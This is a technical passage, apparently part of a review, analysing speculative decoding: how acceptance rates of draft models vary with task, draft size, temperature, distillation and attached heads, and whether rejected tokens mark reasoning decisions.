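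Despite this weakness, converting lengths to rates helps in comparing published figures. Red Hat's *Performance improvements with speculative decoding in vLLM for gpt-oss* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 45.4%, 35.6% and 28.3% for an attached head that proposed two, three or four tokens per round in chat. These percentages are shares of all proposed tokens, not acceptance rates in the sense used here, so they fall as the draft gets longer even if the per-token rate stays the same. The acceptance lengths were 1.91, 2.07 and 2.13, which convert to nearly identical per-token rates of 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56.

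### Differences within a task

Prompts with long inputs produced higher rates still. In a separate part of SPEED-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and its 1-billion-parameter draft model had an acceptance length of 3.12 for completing code or sorting passages of text, and 2.47 for creative writing, with inputs of about 1,000 tokens. These lengths are equivalent to rates of about 0.84 and 0.68. With 8,000-token inputs, the lengths were slightly higher, at 3.21 and 2.60. Sorting passages mostly involves copying text from the prompt, which helps explain the high rate.

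Acceptance varies even more between individual requests than between categories. Liu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter draft model propose up to 20 tokens at each position while Llama 3 70B edited code. The average number of tokens gained per check ranged from about 5.6 to 18.3 across requests. They suggest that the draft follows the target closely on some requests but soon diverges on others. A task average is therefore a poor guide to how well the draft will predict the target on any one request.

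Acceptance also varies by language. In *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026) tested two pairs of models on translation from English and short-story writing in nine languages with little text on the web, such as Quechua and Yoruba, and four with a great deal, such as Spanish and Chinese. Acceptance was generally higher in languages with more text available. This relationship was weaker for stories, which have no correct version for the models to converge on, than for translation. Paudel and colleagues suggest that a sentence has only a few good translations, so two models that both learn a language well produce similar ones.

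If that explanation is right, a small model can predict a large one without learning anything specific to it, because both may have learned the same correct answer. Such agreement is still useful to a forecaster, but it would fail where the large model makes an unusual choice or an error of its own.

### Larger drafts

For LaMDA under greedy decoding, increasing the draft from 100 million to 8 billion parameters raised the acceptance rate from 0.61 to 0.75. Each doubling in size added roughly two percentage points, both below and above 2 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports a similar log-linear pattern for a draft design called Scylla, with each doubling of the draft's capacity adding about the same amount to acceptance. The gains were less even when T5-XXL summarized text under greedy decoding. Increasing the draft from 77 to 250 million parameters added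 eight points, but increasing it from 250 to 800 million added one.

If the acceptance rate kept rising by two percentage points with each doubling of the draft's size, a draft as large as LaMDA would reach only about 0.83, while an exact copy of LaMDA would reach 1. Three data points are too few to tell whether the gains accelerate as the draft approaches the target's size, or whether two models of equal size that were trained separately would still disagree on a substantial share of tokens.

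Few published acceptance rates are for drafts close to the target's size, because such drafts save little time. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) reports that throughput is typically highest when the draft is tens to hundreds of times smaller than the target. Paudel and colleagues tested larger drafts, with 2 and 4 billion parameters for a 9-billion-parameter target. Acceptance in translation rose with draft size in every language, but speed did not always improve.

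The size ratio alone is a poor guide to the acceptance rate. In SPEED-Bench, Llama 3.3 has about 60 times as many parameters as its separate draft model, and Qwen3 235B has nearly 400 times as many as its own, yet their mean acceptance lengths are almost equal. One reason may be that Qwen3 235B uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, about 37 times as many as its draft model has.

### Temperature

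Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the mean acceptance length for Llama 3.3 70B with a separate draft model from 2.44 to 1.98, or an acceptance rate of about 0.68 to 0.54. For Qwen3 235B the drop was smaller, from 2.43 to 2.21, or about 0.67 to 0.61. In older results, the same change lowered T5-XXL's acceptance rates with neural drafts by 11 to 18 percentage points but hardly affected the rates for LaMDA's two larger drafts. LaMDA sampled only from its 40 most likely tokens, which may have limited the drop.

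At temperature 1, the acceptance rate measures how much the two models' probability distributions overlap, so a draft model can have the same top token as the target and still lose acceptance by giving that token too little probability. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) finds that this is common because draft models tend to spread their probability more widely than their targets do. Lowering the draft's temperature alone made accepted runs significantly longer.

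In the earlier two-token example, the target's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the draft's were 0.6 and 0.4, and the overlap was 0.7. Lowering the draft's temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes its probabilities to about 0.69 and 0.31 and raises the overlap to 0.79. The change adds no information about the text and leaves the draft's ranking of the tokens the same. Some of the overlap lost at temperature 1 therefore comes from overconfidence or underconfidence that can be corrected, rather than from a lack of information about the target's probabilities.

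Software can also affect the size of the drop. With an attached head, Llama 3.3's mean length fell only from 2.44 to 2.37, but Abramovich and colleagues ran the head at temperature 1 on a later version of the serving software than they used for the separate draft. The acceptance rule may also have differed, since *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) reports that sampled guesses and top-token guesses are both common.

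The speedup appears to decline gradually as temperature rises. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) measured the speed of Llama 3.1 8B on short programming tasks, using a system that switches between copying and a trained draft head. The speedup was 2.57 times at temperature 0, 2.29 at 0.4 and 2.05 at 0.8. The system was 13% faster than a trained draft head alone at temperature 0, but only 2% faster at 0.8. The paper attributes the shrinking advantage to more varied output, which leaves fewer repeated phrases to copy.

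### A study with the opposite ranking

In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) found average acceptance rates of 0.565 for chat, 0.538 for code, 0.532 for grade-school word problems and 0.518 for algebra. The target model was a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, and the draft model was the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Abdellatif used 50 prompts for each type of task and stopped every answer after 64 tokens.

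Abdellatif's rates are plain averages of the chance of acceptance, min(1, p/q), over every token in the draft's trees, so they are not acceptance rates in the usual sense. At every step, the draft built a tree of up to eight tokens, reaching at most three tokens ahead. The average counted the draft's lower-ranked choices as much as its first choice, and it included continuations of choices that the target would probably have rejected.

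This kind of average understates the acceptance rate for predictable text. Suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the draft gives them 0.90 and 0.10. If proposed, the first would always be accepted and the second would be accepted one time in five, for an average of 0.60. The true acceptance rate is 0.92, because the draft would rarely propose the second token. If the target instead gives each token 0.5 and the draft gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the average over the tree rises to 0.92, although the true acceptance rate falls slightly to 0.90.

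Chat had the highest average entropy of the four tasks, at 1.25 nats, compared with 0.89 for both code and word problems, so the averaging method probably favoured chat over those two. It can't explain why algebra came last, because algebra's entropy was also high, at 1.15 nats. Abdellatif suggests that the small draft model lacked the arithmetic ability to pick the right numbers and symbols. That could well be true of a model this old and small, but the newer Qwen3 draft does better on mathematics than on most other tasks.

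The draft's training may also have helped it with chat. According to its model card, TinyLlama was fine-tuned on a variant of UltraChat, and Abdellatif took the chat prompts from a version of the same dataset. When Paudel and colleagues trained drafts to imitate their targets, acceptance tended to improve on prompts like those in the training data, but the improvement carried over poorly to other tasks in the same language.

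Finally, "chat" in this study and "roleplay" in SPEED-Bench are different kinds of text. Assistants often open their replies with stock phrases, which make up a large part of a 64-token answer, while a roleplay prompt calls for the voice of a particular character. Abdellatif attributes the high chat score to formulaic expressions that both models tend to use. The two studies are compatible if ordinary assistant replies are easy to predict and invented dialogue is hard. But Abdellatif's ranking is much weaker evidence about tasks in general than SPEED-Bench's, because of its averaging method and because it covers only one pair of models.

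### What simple predictors achieve

Under greedy decoding, the unigram draft proposes the same token every time, yet it matched 13% of the tokens in T5-XXL's summaries. The bigram draft matched 23% in summarization and 20% in translation. Neither draft contains any information about how T5-XXL processes its input, and their matches come from how often common words and word pairs occur.

Copying can do much better where the output repeats the input. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks to change one data type in a short Python program. Most of the answer repeats the original code, so a search for matching phrases predicts long stretches of it. On code editing, with up to 20 guesses at each position, copying averaged 7.27 tokens per check, compared with 4.24 for a trained draft head. Copying also beat a newer type of head on graduate-level science questions, by 4.20 to 2.78, because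 the target's long reasoning repeated its own variables, equations and phrases. On grade-school mathematics, where there was less to repeat, copying gained only 1.41 tokens per check, including the target's own.

SPEED-Bench allows a rough estimate of how much repetition contributes to the differences between tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, the 1-billion-parameter draft model added 1.72 tokens per check on coding and 1.14 on roleplay, a gap of 0.58. Copying added 0.54 on coding and 0.15 on roleplay, a gap of 0.39. If the draft model also predicted nearly everything that copying did, repetition could account for about two-thirds of the draft model's advantage on coding over roleplay. In the multilingual category, copying added 0.91 tokens per check, more than half of the draft model's 1.59.

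Copying alone doesn't explain the remaining successes, but they don't necessarily reflect knowledge of the particular target. Both separate draft models in SPEED-Bench come from the same model family as their targets. An unrelated draft model of the same size would serve as a control, because any agreement with the target would have to come from general knowledge of language and the task.

Abramovich and colleagues also tested prompts made of random tokens, a common shortcut in speed tests. The target, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, usually replied that the user seemed to have pasted a block of mixed-language text and asked what they wanted to do with it. In one such reply, an attached head reached an acceptance length of 3.44 out of a possible 4, equivalent to an acceptance rate of about 0.90. Its average on the benchmark's real prompts was 2.25, or a rate of about 0.62. In another case, the target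 responded to a single term among the random tokens by writing a guide to building a video game. The acceptance length for that reply was only 1.88, or a rate of about 0.50, with the same target and the same kind of draft.

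## How much do draft models depend on information from the target?

A small model from a different developer can reach an acceptance rate of 0.52 to 0.79 on everyday text without being trained on the target's outputs. Training on those outputs raises the rate, but draft models trained this way can fail on text unlike their training data. A much smaller network can draft about as well as a separate model if it has access to the target's internal activations, but these exist only after the target has processed the text.

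### Types of draft model

The table sorts drafting methods by the information they have about the target.

| Drafting method | Information about the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase table or copying | None beyond the text so far | Bigram table |
| External model from another family | None, but general knowledge of language | Qwen2.5 0.5B drafting for Llama 3 70B |
| External model from the same family | Similar training data and methods | Llama 3.2 1B drafting for Llama 3.3 70B |
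| External model trained on the target | The target's text or probabilities on sample prompts | T5-Small trained on the outputs of T5-XL |
| Attached draft head | The target's activations for the current text, plus training on its outputs | Medusa, EAGLE, multi-token prediction |

Draft models can't be sharply divided by how much they depend on the target. Developers often train their small models partly on the outputs of their larger ones, so a draft model from the same family as the target may already have learned from a model closely related to it.

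### Drafts from another family

*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* gives acceptance rates for ten draft models, each paired with 13 targets. The drafts came from Meta's OPT family and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The targets generated continuations of everyday scenes from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The families divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers converted each target's text into the draft's tokens before comparing the models.

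Two of the drafts, OPT-2.7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, predict ordinary text about equally well, with perplexities of 17.4 and 17.9 on HellaSwag. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Comparing these two drafts shows how much it helps for a draft to be from the same family as its target.

| Target | OPT-2.7B draft | Qwen2.5-0.5B draft |
|---|---|---|
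| OPT-13B | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| OPT-66B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each draft model does better on targets from its own family, but only by one to three percentage points. The choice of target matters far more. OPT-66B was the easiest target for all ten drafts, including the six Qwen models, so its text was probably easy for any competent language model to predict. A high acceptance rate between related models is therefore weak evidence that the small model has captured anything specific to the large one.

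These results cover only one kind of text. Everyday scenes probably leave less room for models to differ than specialised or creative writing does.

### Capability and resemblance

Across the 130 pairs, the draft's perplexity was the main factor in the acceptance rate, while the target's perplexity had no consistent effect. The perplexities were measured on HellaSwag's own text, not on the targets' output, so a model's general ability to predict text is a good guide to how well it will predict another model.

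Benchmark scores are a much worse guide to acceptance rates. In *Decoding Speculative Decoding*, Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2024) ran more than 350 experiments, mostly with LLaMA-65B and OPT-66B as targets under greedy decoding. They found little correlation between a draft's accuracy on HellaSwag or MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and the number of tokens accepted per round. Their explanation is that most tokens in a sentence are not content words and don't affect whether an answer is correct. For example, a draft can match nearly every "the" and "of" in an explanation and still pick the wrong option.

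Capability may still matter. Yan and colleagues found that within the OPT family, larger draft models consistently had more tokens accepted. Models this small may also all score close to chance on MMLU, which would leave little variation in accuracy to correlate with acceptance rates.

Yan and colleagues also made a draft by cutting LLaMA-7B down to five layers, without the long retraining that normally follows such pruning. LLaMA-65B accepted 2.6 to 2.7 of the draft's tokens per round on three datasets. Llama 2 70B, a target from the next generation, accepted almost as many. The draft had evidently kept information from LLaMA-7B that was useful for predicting more than one target.

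Resemblance matters more when developers have changed how the target writes. *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) tested LLaMA drafts with at most 160 million parameters. On instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the greedy acceptance rate was 0.76 with LLaMA-13B as the target but only 0.49 with Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations. On translation, the rates were 0.55 and 0.36. The two targets are the same size, so the drop must come from the change in behaviour.

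Part of that drop may reflect how predictable each target is, since models without chat training often repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and repetitive text is easy to draft. Even so, the comparison suggests that a small model that predicts a large one well may stop doing so after the large one is trained further, even if neither model's size changes.

### Scaling with size and training data

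In *SDSL*'s results, replacing an OPT-125M draft with OPT-2.7B raised the acceptance rate by 6.5 to 8.3 points, depending on the target. This is 1.5 to 1.9 points for each doubling in size, slightly less than the two points per doubling for LaMDA's drafts. But the gains can shrink quickly. With Qwen2.5-72B as the target, replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 draft with a 1.5-billion one added 4.2 points, while doubling the size from there to 3 billion added only 0.6. The draft's perplexity followed the same pattern, falling from 17.9 to 13.7 and then to 12.6.

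*SDSL* summarises these results in a linear formula,

α = Ax + By + C,

where x is the draft's perplexity, y is the target's, and A, B and C are constants fitted to the measurements. Earlier research on pretraining had already related perplexity to model size and the amount of training data. Combining the two relationships gives an estimate of a draft's acceptance rate before anyone trains it. The estimate assumes that the draft and target learned from similar data in similar ways, and *SDSL* warns that heavy later training of either model could make it inaccurate.

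For attached heads, *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* measures acceptance in tokens per round. Its fitted formula, 4.61 + 0.74 log₁₀(D), where D is the number of layers in the head, gives 4.61 tokens for a one-layer head and 5.35 for a ten-layer head. Adding training text helped less than adding layers. Increasing the head's pretraining from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens of general text raised acceptance from 5.13 to 5.43 tokens per round, with no clear improvement after 50 billion. These heads propose trees of guesses, so the figures can't be converted into acceptance rates.

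### Training on the target's outputs

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The simplest form uses only text that the large model has written. A richer form also uses the probabilities the large model gave to each possible token. For example, the probabilities might show that the target gave "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30%, while the text contains only the name it sampled.

In *DistillSpec*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2023) applied distillation to draft models, including a 77-million-parameter T5 model drafting for a 3-billion-parameter one. Distillation made speculative decoding 10% to 45% faster than it was with the original drafts. Training drafts on the target's text alone worked poorly compared with training them on its probabilities. How much a draft improved at the task itself was only weakly related to how much more useful it became as a draft, which is consistent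 with Yan and colleagues' finding.

Zhou and colleagues trained the draft model on text it wrote itself, which takes much less compute than generating text with the target, and used the target's probabilities at each position as the training signal. This worked about as well as training on the target's text. They also proved that if the average total variation distance between the two models on the draft's own outputs is ε, and outputs are T tokens long, the acceptance rate is at least 1 − Tε. This bound is weak for long outputs. For 100 tokens, it is 0.9 when ε is 0.001 but falls to 0 when ε is 0.01.

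Some of what the drafts learned carried over to other tasks and targets. Distilling a draft on grade-school mathematics raised the average speedup with greedy decoding from 1.93 to 2.21 times on 23 reasoning tasks it wasn't trained on. A draft distilled from the 3-billion-parameter T5 sped up the 11-billion-parameter version by 7% to 37% more than an undistilled draft. Distillation therefore probably improves a draft's predictions in general as well as its match to the particular target.

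Zhou and colleagues contrast their approach with Online Speculative Decoding, a method from the same year that keeps distilling the draft model as users' requests change.

Distillation can also work across families. *AdaSPEC* (2025) reports acceptance rates for CodeGen-350M, a small programming model from Salesforce, drafting for Microsoft's Phi-2. With *DistillSpec*'s method, the best rates were 0.87 on short programming problems and 0.58 on general instructions. *AdaSPEC*'s own method leaves some tokens out of training so that the draft model can use its limited capacity on the rest. It raised the acceptance rate by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points in nine of ten combinations of task and model pair, and by 15 points in the tenth.

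Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found, in *Flatter Tokens Are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training*, that a draft learns most from tokens where the target spreads its probability over many options. Where the target strongly favours one token, the draft soon learns all it can. Training on only the half of the samples with the flattest distributions more than halved training time and kept the final speedup within 4% of that from the full dataset. Much of what a draft still has to learn about its target therefore seems to concern cases where the target does not strongly favour one token.

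### Training for acceptance

Most distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which heavily penalises a draft for giving almost no probability to a token that the target might produce. A draft that matched the target exactly would have a KL divergence of zero and an acceptance rate of 1. Real drafts are too small to match the target everywhere, so the draft with the lowest divergence doesn't always have the highest acceptance rate.

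*LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimising the KL divergence spreads the curve across all the peaks and gives an overlap of 50.2%. Minimising total variation distance, which is one minus the overlap, gives 60.2%.

Total variation distance is harder to train with, because when the draft gives a token too little probability, the correction is proportional to that probability. If the target gives a token 0.5 and an untrained draft gives it 0.001, training barely raises the draft's probability. With KL divergence, the correction depends on the target's 0.5. Samarin and colleagues therefore start mostly with KL divergence and shift towards total variation distance as the acceptance rate rises. Across six targets with 8 to 685 billion parameters, this approach and a related one increased average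 acceptance length by up to 8–10%.

Greedy decoding needs a different training objective from sampling. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a draft with the same split is ideal under sampling. Under greedy decoding, a draft that samples from that split is right only 60% of the time, and putting all the probability on the top token would work better. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate objectives for greedy decoding and sampling, both of which aim to maximise the expected number of accepted tokens per round.

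The newest of these methods, from *TVP* (Sharma, 2026), also moves gradually from correcting neglected tokens to maximising acceptance. It increased acceptance length by 9.8% over standard training when fine-tuning existing drafts, and by 6.2% to 12.9% over the public training recipes for DFlash2, a recent draft design. Plain total variation distance was only 1.5% behind in fine-tuning, although Zhou and colleagues had found that it was usually not the best choice. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues trained separate language models, whereas Sharma trained attached heads.

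Gains of this size are modest improvements in prediction. With seven guesses per round, raising the acceptance rate from 0.80 to 0.83 increases the tokens gained per check from 4.16 to 4.56, or about 10%.

### How attached heads work

Medusa, an early design, adds several small output layers to the top of the target. They all use the same activations, and each guesses the token at a different distance ahead, without regard to the other guesses. Multi-token prediction is similar in purpose, but the developer trains the drafting module together with the target from the start, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model. EAGLE, the most widely used family of attached heads, drafts one token after another:

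1. The target processes the text so far. At each position it produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it calculates the probabilities of the next token.
2. The head joins each hidden state to the numerical code for a token and compresses the pair into a list of the original length.
3. One or a few neural-network layers process the result, and an output layer, in the original design the target's own, turns it into probabilities for the next token.
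4. The head picks a token. The target has not processed this token yet, so no hidden state exists for it. The head uses its own output as a substitute and repeats the process for the following token.
5. The target checks the guesses. This produces true hidden states for the accepted tokens, and the next round starts from them.

EAGLE-3, the current version, combines hidden states from several of the target's layers.

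The acceptance rate of such a head is weak evidence about outside prediction because the target has already done most of the computation needed to interpret the text. A forecaster could use the head only after running the target on all the text up to the point of the forecast. That might avoid the computation needed to generate a reply, but the large model would still have to process the prompt.

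The rate is evidence of how much the target's activations already determine its upcoming tokens. For DeepSeek R1 the average was about 0.70, so a small module could usually recover the next few tokens from the target's current state. Some of those tokens would have been predictable without the activations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the EAGLE-3 head and a separate 1-billion-parameter model had the same mean acceptance length under greedy decoding, 2.44. The activations allowed a small head to match a full language model, but the head did not predict the target better overall than the separate model did from the text alone.

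The results differ between tasks. On coding, Abramovich and colleagues measured acceptance lengths of 3.00 for the head and 2.72 for the separate model, which convert to acceptance rates of about 0.81 and 0.75. On multilingual prompts, the lengths were 1.71 for the head and 2.59 for the separate model. One likely reason is that EAGLE-3 heads usually save time by choosing from only about 32,000 common tokens. In tests with gpt-oss-120b, about 22% of the tokens in multilingual answers were missing from such a list, so a head limited to it could not propose them.

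The separate model also lost less accuracy than the head did when drafting further ahead. This fits how the head works, since each additional guess relies more on the head's own substitutes for the target's hidden states and less on the true ones.

A draft head can fail to predict the next token even when the target's activations contain the information it needs. With Qwen3-Next as the target, a built-in multi-token prediction module had an average acceptance length of 2.81, compared with 2.36 for an EAGLE-3 head added later. These lengths are equivalent to acceptance rates of about 0.77 and 0.65, so the EAGLE-3 head must have missed information that was available in the activations.

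### Failures outside the training conditions

Draft models trained for a particular target can fail badly on texts longer than those in their training. Abramovich and colleagues measured how many tokens Llama 3.3 70B gained per check when completing code or sorting passages. With the EAGLE-3 head, it gained 2.93 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens, 2.59 on 2,000 and 1.19 on 8,000. This corresponds to a drop in acceptance rate from about 0.80 to 0.16. The separate 1-billion-parameter model did slightly better on the longer inputs, so the target's text had not become harder to predict.

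To study the cause, Abramovich and colleagues trained new heads for gpt-oss-120b on texts of up to 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell rapidly once inputs exceeded the training length. Applying YaRN, which adjusts how a model represents token positions, restored much of the lost accuracy without retraining the heads. Since YaRN adds no information about the target, much of the failure must have come from how the heads handled unfamiliar positions.

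Draft models also become less accurate as outputs grow longer. In *Test-Time Speculation*, Kumar, Sanghavi and Das (2026) tested three trained drafts for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and programming problems that required long reasoning. Acceptance length fell steadily as the output grew. With EAGLE-3 it was down to 1.1 after about 20,000 tokens, so the target was rejecting almost every first guess. Acceptance length also fell with PARD, a separate language model fine-tuned for drafting that doesn't use the target's activations, so reliance on those activations can't be the whole explanation.

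Kumar and colleagues found that their EAGLE-3 head became worse at predicting the next token of its target, Llama 3.1 8B, as the output grew longer, even though the target became more certain of that token. By 12,000 tokens, the head gave the target's most likely token a probability of only about 1 in 600. They attribute the decline to training on sequences that are usually shorter than 2,000 tokens.

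The proposed remedy is to keep training the draft model while it is in use. The target already computes its probabilities for the proposed tokens when it checks them, so the system can use those probabilities to update the draft during the same response. This increased acceptance length by 41% on average and by up to 72%. The improvement was larger for longer outputs because the draft had more corrections to learn from.

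*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), however, found no decline in acceptance over 16,000 tokens of reasoning when the draft models were independent language models.

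## Do rejected tokens mark the points where the large model decides something?

Some rejected tokens mark points where the large model decides something, but many differ only in wording, and an acceptance rate counts both the same way. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model predicted the tokens of a 32-billion-parameter one, fewer than half of its wrong tokens changed the meaning of the sentence. A draft model can therefore have a high acceptance rate but miss the few tokens that determine the answer, or have a low rate because of harmless differences in phrasing.

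### How an average can hide the choices

Suppose that 95 of the 100 tokens in a response are routine and the other five determine its conclusion. A draft model that misses only five tokens has an acceptance rate of 0.95, whether those are the five that determine the conclusion or five routine ones.

More generally, if decisions make up a share d of all tokens, a draft with greedy acceptance rate α must predict at least

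1 − (1 − α)/d

of them correctly. For α = 0.95, this minimum is 75% when a fifth of tokens are decisions, but zero when only a twentieth are. A high rate guarantees something about decisions only if decisions are more common than misses.

### Acceptance along a chain of reasoning

Meng's *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (October 2026) examines which tokens a draft model misses while the target model reasons. The target, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, worked through 500 mathematics problems. Two external draft models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, proposed five tokens per round. One was the smaller model in the same DeepSeek series, and the other was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The runs used both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and produced about 1.78 million checking rounds.

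The Qwen draft, which Meng calls "cross-family", is still related to the target. DeepSeek made the target by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1. The draft shares nearly all of the target's vocabulary but lacks that training in long reasoning.

Meng compared the first and second halves of each problem's rounds to test whether acceptance falls as the reasoning gets longer. The share of proposals accepted per round was about 3 percentage points higher in the second half with the DeepSeek draft, and 6 to 7 points higher with the Qwen draft. Between 30% and 45% of the rise came from a shift towards numbers and operators, which are easy to predict. Few solutions were very long, so the finding is solid only up to about 8,000 tokens for greedy decoding and 12,000 for sampling.

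The comparison leaves out responses that ran to the limit of about 16,000 tokens, which happened on 46 of the 500 problems under greedy decoding. In these responses, the target kept rechecking its work and never reached a correct answer. The draft's acceptance rate on them was close to 0.99, among its highest.

### Reflection words

The type of token mattered much more than its position. Meng separated out words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which often appear where a reasoning model questions its last step or changes its approach.

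| Tokens and measure | DeepSeek draft | Qwen draft |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and operators, all settings | 0.93 or more | 0.93 or more |
| Reflection words, greedy agreement | 0.747 | 0.367 |
| Reflection words, α under sampling | 0.788 | 0.444 |

The Qwen draft continued calculations about as reliably as the DeepSeek draft, but it was much worse at predicting reflection. A likely reason is that it wasn't trained in long reasoning. A small model can thus handle the subject matter well and still be bad at predicting when the large model will change its approach.

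Meng describes rejections as concentrating on reflection words. These words are rejected more often than other tokens. With the DeepSeek draft under sampling, α was about 0.92 overall and 0.79 at reflection words. But reflection words make up only 0.85% of the target's tokens, so they account for only about 2% of all rejections. If the draft had missed every reflection word, its overall acceptance rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

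The categories also describe the token the draft proposed. If the target would have written "wait" and the draft proposed an ordinary word, the miss counts against ordinary words. The figures for reflection words therefore mostly count false alarms and may leave out many places where the target would have changed course but the draft didn't.

Meng then tried to fix the weakness by training the DeepSeek draft further on about 10,000 correct solutions. One version gave all tokens equal weight, another gave reflection words about four times the usual weight, and a third gave more weight to high-entropy positions. Neither special weighting gained more tokens per check than equal weighting. The extra weight on reflection words was counterproductive because the draft began proposing them where the target did not.

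Equal weighting raised agreement at reflection words from 0.645 to 0.709 on a subset of 100 problems, but tokens per check did not improve. Meng suggests that the target's behaviour at these points may be inherently variable. A simpler explanation for the missing speedup is that reflection words make up only 0.85% of tokens, so a gain of 6.4 points there adds only about 0.05 points to the average. A draft could therefore become noticeably better at predicting changes of course without visibly changing the figures that researchers usually publish.

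All of this comes from one target, one kind of problem and one random seed.

### Why temperature affects agreement more than overlap

On the first 100 problems, Meng also varied the temperature of the DeepSeek draft and the target together.

| Temperature | Agreement, all tokens | α, all tokens | Agreement, reflection words | α, reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.707 | 0.785 |
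| 0.6 | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.636 | 0.802 |
| 0.9 | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.809 |

Agreement here is the share of the draft's proposed tokens that match the target's most likely token. Under greedy decoding, this is ordinary greedy agreement. Under sampling, the draft picks tokens at random from its predicted distribution, so it sometimes proposes a token other than its own most likely one.

If the draft model is a perfect copy of the target, temperature changes how often the draft draws the target's top token, but the acceptance rate α stays at 1 because the two distributions are identical. Suppose both models give two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.3, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, so the draft draws the target's top token 94% of the time. At a temperature of 0.9, they are 0.72 and 0.28, and the draft draws the top token 72% of the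 time.

The main reason agreement falls as temperature rises must be that the draft draws lower-ranked tokens more often. Meng attributes the drop to changes in the ranking of tokens, but temperature cannot reorder the tokens at a given position. The drop is largest at reflection words because the probabilities there are more evenly spread.

The stable α means that the draft model is about equally good at every temperature at estimating how often the target would write "wait", even though single runs become harder to predict as temperature rises.

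### Uncertain tokens and forking tokens

Reflection words are a rough stand-in for decisions. A more general approach is to look for tokens where the large model is uncertain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, meaning the next token was almost certain. Only a fifth were above 0.672 nats, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

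The most uncertain tokens included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", while the most certain were word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Lowering the temperature at the most uncertain fifth of tokens hurt the model's scores far more than lowering it at all the others. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as training on all tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on the 2025 contest by 11 points more than training on all tokens did.

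These results show that uncertain tokens matter a great deal as a group, but they don't show that each one is a decision. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified words and phrases that set out the plan of a solution. Most of these planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. At many of the others, the model could phrase the same step in several ways.

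A direct way to test whether a token decides something is to change it and see how the answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took one response to each question and, at each token, substituted every alternative the model had given a probability of at least 5%, up to ten in all. They generated 30 continuations from each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. A token is a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative would lead to a very different set of answers.

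In one case, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the response named Mia Sara, after which nearly every continuation ended with the wrong name. The name is easy to recognise as the point where the answer changed, but a less obvious example came from a word problem, where the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

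Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the likely outcome. They found at least one such change in 27% of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, 43% of those to a broad multiple-choice exam and 63% of those to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names. They found none for a simple coin-flipping puzzle. In many responses, then, no token the model chose abruptly changed the likely answer.

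Less likely tokens could still have shifted the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a sampled response would finish without including any token that greatly shifts the outcome. The average for each task was between 0.13 and 0.33. Small risks at many positions add up, so even a draft model that ranks the same token first as the large model at every position could be poor at predicting the outcome of a sampled response.

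### Mismatches that change the reasoning

None of these entropy and forking studies used a draft model. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, connected forks to a small model's errors. They ran DeepSeek's R1-1.5B over 7.6 million tokens of responses from the larger R1-32B and recorded where the small model's most likely next token differed from the large model's. Both models were distilled from R1.

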